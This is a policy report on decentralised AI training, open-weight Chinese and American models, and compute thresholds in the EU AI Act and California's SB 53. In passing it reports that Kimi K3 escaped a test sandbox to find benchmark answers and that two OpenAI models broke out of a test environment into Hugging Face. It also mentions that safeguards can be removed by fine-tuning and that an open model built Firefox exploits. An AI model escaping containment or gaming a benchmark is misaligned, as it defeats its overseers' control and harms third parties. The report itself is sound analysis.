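The second row applies to a network of strangers, which would have to borrow 11% of all AI chips, a large share, for over three months. The network could use fewer chips and train for longer, but even a nine-month run, about the longest that is worthwhile, would require about 650,000 H100-equivalents.

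Chips that are idle only at night are of limited use, because the run needs others to replace them in the morning. Few owners have much to spare at present. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes demand for AI chips as still exceeding supply. An owner with free capacity can rent it out for dollars, so a network has to pay at least as much or accept chips that nobody else wants. Cruz plans to do the latter, training on older chips that no longer suit frontier developers and on machines that cloud companies rent at discounts of up to 90% because the companies can take them back at short notice. This could lower the cost per operation considerably if the interruptions don't waste too much work.

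### Paying people to take part

Bitcoin's way of paying for compute is difficult to copy for training. Anyone can check a miner's winning number almost instantly, so the network can pay strangers without trusting them. No such test exists for a training update, and Gensyn acknowledges that repeating the calculation on another device may not expose a cheat, because different chips give slightly different results. Systems like Covenant AI's Gauntlet and INTELLECT-2's fingerprints reduce the problem, but the checking takes compute.

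The network also has to fund the payments. Gensyn says a network can give early contributors large rewards in its own tokens, which they hope will rise in value as more people join, then reduce the rewards once the network is large enough. Gensyn warns that this can attract plenty of hardware without creating any demand for what it produces. Bitcoin avoids that problem because people want the coin itself. The value of a training network's tokens should eventually depend on whether customers pay for its models, and customers can already download better models for free.

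Until then, contributors' income depends on crypto prices. Bittensor's token fell as much as 23% within hours of Covenant AI's departure, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026), so anyone renting a server in dollars to earn that token would have lost nearly a quarter of their income. A company that trains on a multi-year contract does not face this risk.

### Why the founders expect more

People who build and fund these networks expect them to do much better. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) describes decentralised networks as a third competitor in the AI race, closing the gap faster than either the United States or China. Growth rates up to 2025 support this, but they are measured from a small base, equal to 20 minutes of work for one chip.

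Cruz has a better argument. He agrees that methods like Covenant AI's, in which every participant holds a full copy of the model, bring diminishing returns beyond a couple of dozen nodes, and he sees no viable path to a frontier model that way. If the network splits the model across machines instead, new machines can make a larger model possible, and not all of them have to add another copy. This avoids part of the replica penalty but doesn't reduce the number of operations. Cruz stopped his own 100-billion-parameter test after two days because of the cost.

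From Folding@home and Bitcoin, Epoch AI estimates that networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, and that with longer training their runs could use 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It says this would let the present growth rate of 20-fold a year last three to six years, which looks too long. At that rate, compute would grow 50-fold in 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8, so a network would reach its limit well before the five years it needs to catch up. The comparisons therefore support Epoch AI's doubts about this decade more strongly than its own timetable does.

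### The gap in late 2026

A year after the study, the growth has stalled. The largest decentralised run should have reached about 6×10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026 on the 20-fold trend. The record is still Covenant-72B's 4.8×10^23, less than twice the compute of Consilience. Records come in jumps, so one large run could restore the trend, but it would need 12 times the compute of Covenant-72B.

Some later projects have larger models but did very little training. Cruz's Orion-100B processed only 1.1 billion tokens, which took about 7×10^20 FLOP, or 1/700 of Covenant-72B's compute. Victor's *Bittensor This Week* reports a demonstration with 176 billion parameters on four machines. The group that took over Covenant AI's subnet has prepared a model with 110 billion parameters, but greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a starting version with random weights and no pre-training.

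Grok 4 is still the largest run that Epoch AI knows of, so the gap in known runs remains about 1,000-fold. But the size of the largest run is no longer a good measure of the compute a frontier model requires. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP each (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that this figure includes post-training. 10^26 FLOP is only about 200 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

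The disclosure covers most but not all of the models. Replying to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. He guesses about 3×10^26 FLOP for Fable 5 and 1.5×10^27 for the larger model that Anthropic plans to start pre-training in January 2027. If he is right about the larger model, the gap will soon be about 3,000-fold.

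Kaplan credits better algorithms for the low figures. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, says he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. That would help decentralised training, because a fixed target is far easier to reach than one that grows fivefold a year. At Covenant-72B's cost per operation, 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $400 million to $600 million, a small fraction of what investors have put into Bitcoin.

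A network that raised the money would still lack Anthropic's unpublished methods. Kaplan adds that compute may remain the most important resource in AI research, and a network would have to pay for its own experiments or wait for other developers to publish equally effective methods.

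## Chinese open-weight models: what decentralised training adds to open release

Anyone with enough hardware can already download and run a strong model, because a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of models that trail the best closed ones by months. Covenant-72B, which was trained in a decentralised way, trails them by years. Decentralised training therefore adds almost nothing to the supply of strong open-weight models today, but it could matter much more if those companies stopped releasing their weights.

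### The supply in late 2026

The best open-weight model in December 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters and comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, it is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. Moonshot began selling access to it on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights two weeks later. DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba also publish strong models. The best American open-weight model is Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December.

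The companies pay for training out of sales, investment or the profits of other businesses. MiniMax and Z.ai can raise money on the stock market, while Amazon and Alibaba can draw on their cloud and retail income. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Once the weights are public, any company with enough chips can offer the same model and take some of Moonshot's sales. Moonshot presumably thinks wide adoption is worth the loss, but it could change its mind.

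Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag in days. He compared each open model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag has not shrunk steadily. Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

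Most other estimates are longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one from the UK's AI Security Institute.

| What was compared | When | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, average over the period | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
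| Cybersecurity | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |

Test scores may also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open ones struggled even with those. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more positive in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, writing that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for valuable work, but that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for.

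### How far a network has to go

Jointly trained models are much further behind than Chinese open-weight models. On Epoch AI's general index, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126 and Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 152. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98. Covenant-72B is much better than INTELLECT-1, but only about level with Llama-2-70B, from July 2023.

The main reason is probably that the networks have used so little compute. INTELLECT-1's estimated score is similar to that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which Alibaba trained at around the same time with about as much compute. If decentralised methods seriously harmed a model's performance, INTELLECT-1 should have scored well below it.

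Training the open models doesn't take frontier amounts of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8×10^24 FLOP. That is about 1% of its estimate for Grok 4, yet Kimi, released six months later, has almost the same score. Kimi's training compute is only 12 times that of Covenant-72B. At Covenant's cost per operation, a run of that size would cost $22 million to $33 million, which a well-funded network could conceivably raise. The network would also need Moonshot's methods and data, which probably cost far more to develop than the run itself.

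### Why release matters for safety

A developer that finds a fault in a closed model can correct or withdraw the model for every user. With an open model, it can only publish a better version and hope people switch. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3 escaped a restricted test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can train later models not to do this, but it cannot change the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

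Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can train the model a little further until it stops refusing. Moonshot therefore tried a safeguard that is harder to undo, leaving material about cyberattacks out of K3.1 Pro's training data. A user who wanted the missing skill would have to find such material and train the model on it.

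The same access helps people who want to make models safer. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post from an account affiliated with Chinese state television, argues that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing it for dangers takes far fewer. Open weights therefore let universities, small companies and governments test a model themselves and build safety tools for it. The argument is sound, although the account has an obvious interest in defending Chinese releases. But an outsider who finds a dangerous fault can't fix it in anyone else's copy.

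Publishing weights doesn't give everyone the same ability to use them. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3.1 Pro's weights would fill 1.5 terabytes, the memory of 19 H100s. Renting those chips at $2 an hour each would cost $38 an hour, which a small company can afford but most individuals can't.

Serving many users takes far more compute. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that runs models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. Running a model with 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on that many tokens would take about 4×10^24 operations a day, or eight times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. The true number is probably lower, because hosts can reuse work on repeated input. Most countries have few chips of their own for this. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute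 since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Kryś and colleagues conclude that releasing a model is not the same as spreading its abilities on a large scale, and that governments can intervene through access to compute. This is true of uses that need a lot of compute, such as running millions of automated scammers. But limiting access to compute does little against a small group that needs to run the model for only a few hours.

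### What a release adds

The danger of a particular release depends on what it lets people do that they could not already do with existing models and tools. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by this marginal risk, and Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to judge decentralised AI the same way.

Moonshot's own figures for K3.1 Pro make a good example. The company tested how many real software flaws each model could exploit:

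| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, already open | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

On this test, the released model did much better than Moonshot's previous model but no better than the best open model already available. The uncut version would have set a new high for open models, so leaving out the data did some good, even though the released model is still good at hacking. The results come from one company's own test and include a rival's model, so the comparison needs an independent check.

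The table also shows that the test can miss the total increase in risk because it looks at releases one by one. Each developer can point to the other's last release and say that its own adds little, while open models keep getting more capable.

Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before the updates containing them reach users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open model, worked out which flaws such fixes repaired and wrote attacks that exploited them. It succeeded against six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 per version. The victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to be able to read files and steal saved passwords.

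Closed models had reached this level earlier. GLM-5.3, released in August, scores 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between March's GPT-5.4 (157) and April's GPT-5.5 (162), though Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The release of GLM-5.3 mainly gave attackers more privacy. OpenAI can refuse requests, notice suspicious use and close accounts, but nobody can do these things when someone runs GLM-5.3 on rented chips.

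Kryś and colleagues suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and defences can keep up. The Firefox case gives reason to doubt that defences can keep up. Defenders had about five months between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.3, and the delay between publishing fixes and delivering them was a known problem. The attacks still worked on recent versions.

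Covenant-72B adds little marginal risk, because anyone who wanted to misuse an open model would choose a better one. The same is true of Teutonic I. Its model card warns about undocumented safety training, but users can already strip the safeguards from stronger models. A jointly trained model would start to add meaningful risk if it overtook the best open models from companies in some dangerous field, which could happen if the training networks improve or if companies stop releasing open models.

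### Signs that the supply could shrink

The Chinese government has considered limiting exports of the country's best models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July report that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to them. On 16 October, two ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse such as software that writes and modifies malicious code by itself.

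The draft has two levels. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says that it would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data. Exporters of other advanced models would need a licence. A Chinese magazine article, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), gives three criteria, any one of which would bring a model under this requirement:

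- its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3 meets the second criterion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, does not, but it meets the third. Neither would need a licence, because the draft exempts technology that is already public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is also over the size limit, and the exemption doesn't apply to it because Baidu has kept it closed.

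Publishing the weights of an unreleased model would count as an export, but the licence would be automatic, so a company could release the model more or less as soon as it filed the paperwork. The controls would not cover foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

So far, the draft has not stopped releases. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, and ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within days. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which is well above the size limit, less than three weeks after the draft. Still, under the system, the government would know about each major release in advance. If it later wanted to stop one, it could make the automatic licence discretionary, which would probably be easier than creating a new system.

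Companies may also close their models for commercial reasons. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through an API in 2025, although 荣 mentions an open version of the later Qwen3.8-Max. Meta gave away its Llama models, but from April 2026 it sold access to Muse Spark without publishing the weights.

Other American companies have become more open, though the models they release are often weaker than those they sell. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the same week it released GPT-5, which scores 9 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Google published Gemma 4 in April 2026 with restrictions on its use. Competition with China may encourage more releases. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

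Amazon's Ergo trails K3.1 Pro by only about three months on Raschka's measure, so even if every Chinese company stopped publishing models, Amazon might soon offer something better than their last ones. Decentralised networks would become a main source of new open models only if the Chinese and American suppliers both stopped, which looks unlikely at the moment.

### What networks could do if it happened

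Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training would become especially important if today's suppliers closed their models. Epoch AI thinks decentralised training networks could produce larger open models than would otherwise exist, provided they keep publishing their weights. They may not, since Pluralis wants future models that nobody can copy.

The existing models would remain available, so a network would have to improve on the last company release to offer anything new. It could train a model from scratch, but matching V4-Pro's pre-training compute would take a run about 20 times as large as Covenant-72B's. If better methods halve the compute needed every nine months, that factor would fall to about 2.5 in a little over two years. But networks learn many of those methods from papers by DeepSeek and other companies, and a company that stopped publishing its weights might well stop publishing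 its methods too.

It is cheaper to start from the last open model and train it further. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from K3 this way, and Kryś and colleagues point out that post-training suits slow connections. INTELLECT-2 was made the same way, though with very small gains. A network that wanted to improve K3.1 Pro would have trouble finding participants, because each would need at least 19 H100s just to hold a compressed copy. It would probably have to choose a smaller model or split a large one among its members.

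If companies stopped releasing open models, open models would fall further behind the frontier. The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open release, as it did for K3.1 Pro in November. Two years after the last company release, a decentralised network whose model had only just matched it would be more than two years behind the frontier. Governments would have much longer to prepare for each new ability before it became freely available.

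### Whether to want such networks

Supporters of decentralised AI want everyone to have access to capable models. Kryś and colleagues describe the hope that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from losing economic and political power to a few AI providers. The marginal test applies to this benefit as well as to the risk. While companies give away much better models, a model trained by a network adds little of either.

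Networks may be more useful as a backup. Moonshot's board or the Chinese government could end a major source of open models with a single decision, and people who had built businesses or public services on those models would get no more updates. A working network would give these users another supplier, though it might not be reliable, since Covenant AI's dispute with Bittensor showed how much power a few insiders can have. Keeping several companies in several countries willing to publish would be a better safeguard, and Ergo is a step towards that.

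The most distinctive benefit of decentralised training is that it could use private data. Much of the world's data, such as conversations, car telemetry and security-camera footage, belongs to people and organisations that don't want to hand it to an AI company. In a decentralised run, each owner could keep its data and share only the model updates computed from it. The data would not have to leave its country, and the resulting model could suit local needs better than one trained on the public web.

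Chinese open models can't provide this, which is a good reason to develop the methods. It doesn't require an open network, though. Hospitals that know one another could train a model together under a contract, and each could be held responsible. They might also prefer to keep the finished model to themselves, because both the updates and the weights can reveal something about the training data.

The main objection to decentralised training is the loss of control. Moonshot could decide to leave hacking material out of K3.1 Pro, and a government can put pressure on Moonshot. A network without central organisers would have nobody to make such a decision or answer for it. Epoch AI adds that if regulation relies on training happening in large data centres, decentralised projects limit the scale of models it can affect. Supporters can reply that no network without central organisers exists yet,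 since even Covenant-72B had a company in charge of its training.

Kryś and colleagues are also concerned about decentralised running of models. An open model normally needs a data centre to serve many people, which a government can find. If participants shared the work of running the model across a peer-to-peer network, there might be no obvious place to intervene. But such a network could run K3.1 Pro just as well as a model its members had trained themselves. For a government that wants to be able to shut models down, decentralised running is a more urgent problem than decentralised training, because strong models are already available.

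## The EU AI Act and California's SB 53: laws that count training compute

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both base legal duties on the number of operations it takes to train a model. The main EU threshold is 10^25 FLOP and California's is 10^26. Both laws count the total wherever the chips are, so a developer can't avoid them by spreading a run over several sites. But both rely mainly on developers to report themselves, and the authorities are less likely to discover an unreported run if it is spread out.

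### What each threshold triggers

The EU regulates a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. California regulates the "frontier developer", meaning whoever trains the model or starts its training.

| Who has duties | Threshold | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model (EU) | 10^23 FLOP | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
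| Provider of a model with "systemic risk" (EU) | 10^25 FLOP | All of the above, and also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | The same |
| Frontier developer (California) | 10^26 FLOP | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers | No civil penalty |
| Large frontier developer (California) | 10^26 FLOP and yearly revenue above $500 million | All of the above, and also publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, and report on risks from using models internally | $1 million per violation |

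The lower EU threshold is a rule of thumb from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model above it normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has abilities that match those of the most advanced models. The provider can dispute this, but it has to supply the evidence and carry out the extra duties while the Commission decides. The Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in the same category if it finds the model's abilities or impact equivalent.

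The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text in force on 27 July. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

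California's law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Under the law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The penalty clause in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies only to large frontier developers, so a small company above the compute threshold faces no civil penalty for ignoring most of its duties.

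The EU AI Act exempts some open-weight developers from part of its requirements. If a model is free, its weights are public and its licence lets anyone use, change and share it, the provider can skip the technical documentation and, if based outside the EU, doesn't need to appoint a representative there. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk don't get these exemptions, nor do models whose licence forbids commercial use. The models Pluralis plans wouldn't qualify either, because users would pay for them and nobody could download the weights.

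SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, and publishing a model for download counts as deploying it. However, the developer's safety plan has to cover the security of weights only if they are unreleased.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first federal compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP, in October 2023, but President Trump revoked the order when he took office. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could still replace California's threshold.

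### Which operations count

As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are public.

This EU rule probably covers most of the work behind a run like INTELLECT-2, where generating practice answers took most of the compute. California counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. SB 53 doesn't mention data generation separately, so it is less clear whether California counts that compute.

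Nothing in either law refers to where the chips are. The Commission offers two ways to estimate training compute. One is the 6ND rule, and the other starts from the hardware:

**training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation**

A provider with several kinds of chip uses their average peak speed, weighted by the number of each. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. An estimate within 30% is acceptable. The method would work as well for servers owned by seventy strangers as for one cluster, if someone has the figures.

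The guidelines also cover how DiLoCo combines work from different sites. A developer that averages or merges several sets of weights has to count the training behind all of them. Low-communication training can push a model over a threshold that ordinary training would not reach. With the compute penalty estimated for 128 separate buildings, Llama 3.1-405B would have taken 9.9×10^25 FLOP, just under California's threshold, instead of 3.8×10^25. The laws would count this total, even though each building would have done less than 10^24 FLOP.

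Some compute does not count in the EU:

- experiments that only taught the developer's staff something
- tests of the finished model
- the training of a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from

Because experiments are exempt, the threshold applies to the compute used for a model, not to the compute used for a company's research. The exemption for parent models helps followers that distill a leader's model, because they count none of the compute used to make that model.

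DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training took 9.7×10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, 3% below the EU threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek probably doesn't have to count the training of the specialist models whose skills it merged into V4-Pro, since they served as parents. Even without them, V4-Pro very likely exceeds the threshold, because the 6ND figure is a little low and the model also went through further training of its own.

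A network could also start from someone else's open model. Under the guidelines, it would normally become a provider only if it added more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Kimi K2.5, that threshold is about 1.9×10^24 FLOP, four times the compute used for Covenant-72B. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers who become providers as exceptional cases.

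### Who answers for a shared run

The table compares several runs with the two main thresholds. The Folding@home row gives the upper estimate of the compute that network could have supplied in 100 days at its peak speed.

| Run | Training compute | Compared with the EU's 10^25 | Compared with California's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8×10^23 FLOP | 21 times too small | 210 times too small |
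| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8×10^24 FLOP | 1.7 times too small | 17 times too small |
| A run on Folding@home | 2×10^25 FLOP | twice the threshold | 5 times too small |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8×10^25 FLOP | 3.8 times the threshold | 2.6 times too small |
| Grok 4 | 5×10^26 FLOP | 50 times the threshold | 5 times the threshold |

Covenant-72B's training compute is far below both thresholds in the table, but nearly five times the 10^23 FLOP at which the EU normally treats a model as general-purpose. Any provider that puts it on the EU market therefore needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, even though the weights are public.

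When many people or organisations develop a model for a consortium or similar group, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, but it decides case by case and may regard the group itself as the provider instead. Covenant AI is the obvious candidate for provider of its model, because it chose the training text, managed the run and published the model, while the participants only supplied updates. A participant who put the finished weights on the market under its own name might be harder to exempt from a provider's obligations.

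California's definition would be harder to apply if a similar network trained a model 210 times larger. A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use the threshold amount of compute. The organiser would have initiated the training, but on other people's chips. A court would probably accept that the organiser had used those chips, since a company that rents chips from a cloud provider also trains on hardware it doesn't own. An individual participant would probably not qualify, because each of 20 equal contributors would have supplied about 5×10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold.

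Even then, SB 53 would require little of the organiser. The main duties and all the civil penalties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. That figure includes the revenue of affiliates, but independent participants are not affiliates because they are not under common control with the organiser. An organiser the size of Covenant AI would have to publish some basic facts about the model and report critical incidents.

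A run on the scale of Folding@home would have more serious consequences in Europe. It would pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP after 48 days at the network's peak speed. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that the run will cross it. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before pre-training, because they normally reserve chips in advance. Organisers who depend on volunteers can't know how many will join, so they would have to track the compute used as the run progressed.

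The organisers would have a good argument against the systemic-risk label: they could tell the Commission that their model was nowhere near the most advanced, which would probably be true. The law counts every operation the volunteers' computers performed, but after the losses from training across scattered computers, the run's effective compute might be only about equal to DeepSeek-V3's.

A volunteer project is less certain to have a provider at all. The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they are free. Volunteers who simply gave a model away might argue that this was not a commercial activity. An organiser outside Europe could also clearly exclude the EU when releasing the model. In that case, a company that built the model into a product for the EU market would become the provider, so the Act would still cover the product.

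The Act would be hardest to apply to a network with no organiser, though none exists yet. Its definition of a provider includes any "other body", which might be broad enough to cover an informal group. But someone would still have to answer the Commission's questions, and a fine would have little effect on a group with no bank account.

### Runs that nobody reports

The EU system starts with a notification from the provider, and California's starts with documents that the developer publishes. This works reasonably well for companies that sell to the public. A developer that spread a training run over many small sites and didn't disclose it would have the same legal duties as one using a single huge data centre, but the authorities would have fewer signs that the run was taking place.

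The Commission can also learn of a breach through three channels that it opened in August, which 高雅 (2026) describes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Anyone can file a complaint, companies that build on a model can report its provider, and people who work with a provider can pass on information confidentially. All three work only if somebody knows about a training run and wants to report it. California's whistleblower rules protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, which would leave out people who only contribute chips to a network.

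OpenAI confirmed that in July 2026 two of its models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. If the Commission learns about events at such a well-known AI company from a blog post, it is unlikely to notice an undisclosed training run on scattered servers. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission has since become more active, and by November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

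The Act can apply even to a model that a company keeps in-house, as Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. This closes a loophole for ordinary businesses, but a group that trained a model for crime or espionage would be unlikely to notify anyone, whatever the definition.

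Kryś and colleagues worry that a developer could divide a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them saw its full size. The usual proposal is to make cloud companies verify their large customers' identities, much as banks do. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, contained such a rule, and the US Commerce Department proposed one in 2024, but SB 53 doesn't include one.

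AI policy writer Dean Ball points out in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that these rules normally exempt smaller customers. They would therefore work much better if cloud companies could compare their records, as Kryś and colleagues suggest. Even then, the rules would not cover people who train on their own chips, which is one argument for registers of chips.

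### Whether compute is a good measure of risk

Supporters of thresholds want an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. Regulators can also check the figure afterwards, and a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies. The article also recommends that each threshold come with a procedure for updating it.

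The critics include the AI researcher Sara Hooker, the philosopher Toby Ord and Ball. Ball argues that as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers, including small ones that lawmakers never meant to burden. Raising the threshold is also a problem, because developers are getting more out of each operation. Ball's example is GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months after its release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important tests. He thinks a threshold is a reasonable way to get a few large companies to talk to the government, but not a lasting basis for regulation.

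Events since then have strengthened his case. Grok 4 is far above both main thresholds, while Kimi K2.5, with almost the same score on Epoch AI's index, is below both. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were each trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so they are not frontier models under SB 53. If Anthropic has trained even one larger model, it still has to publish a safety plan, but the law doesn't require the plan or the reports on new models to cover the smaller ones.

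Ord makes a different objection in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A model can often do better if it spends more compute on each question, for example by reasoning for longer, and no training threshold counts that. He suggests a rule of thumb in which every tenfold increase in this compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training:

**effective compute ≈ pre-training compute × (increase in compute per question)^0.7**

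A model pre-trained with 10^24 FLOP is at a tenth of the EU threshold. If its user uses 10,000 times as much compute on each question, the rule gives 10^24 × 10^2.8, or about 6×10^26 FLOP, which would be above both thresholds. Ord notes that many methods stop helping long before this point, and that the gains are largest in areas where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Separate questions can also run in separate data centres, so the extra compute doesn't have to be in one place.

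Both laws count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. Neither counts the compute used to answer users' questions. Ord considers adding a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models that have learned to make good use of long reasoning, but he thinks this would make the rules more complicated and their boundaries less clear. Counting users' compute directly would be worse, because whether a model was covered would depend on how people used it.

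The EU's law addresses the critics' objections better than California's does. The Commission can designate a capable model below the 10^25 threshold, exempt a weak one above it, and change the threshold. SB 53 covers models based on compute alone. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature would have to pass them. The law's preamble states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. China's draft export controls avoid part of the problem by also covering any model among the ten most capable, regardless of its compute.

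Designation is limited because the Commission has to know about a model and test it before it can act, which takes staff. The Commission also compares models with the most advanced ones of the day, so the standard rises as the frontier advances, even though a model that could help someone make a weapon is no less dangerous once a better one exists.

The number of models above a fixed threshold will also keep growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first known model above 10^26 FLOP. It forecast about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. The low figures for Claude suggest that growth may be slower. But the EU threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models, and a unit of 36 people can't examine hundreds in depth.

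Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would make the work more manageable. It would also exempt even a run on the scale of Folding@home from notification, so the Commission would be less likely to hear about the largest decentralised runs before they finished.

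## Chip export controls and a proposed treaty: rules that follow the hardware

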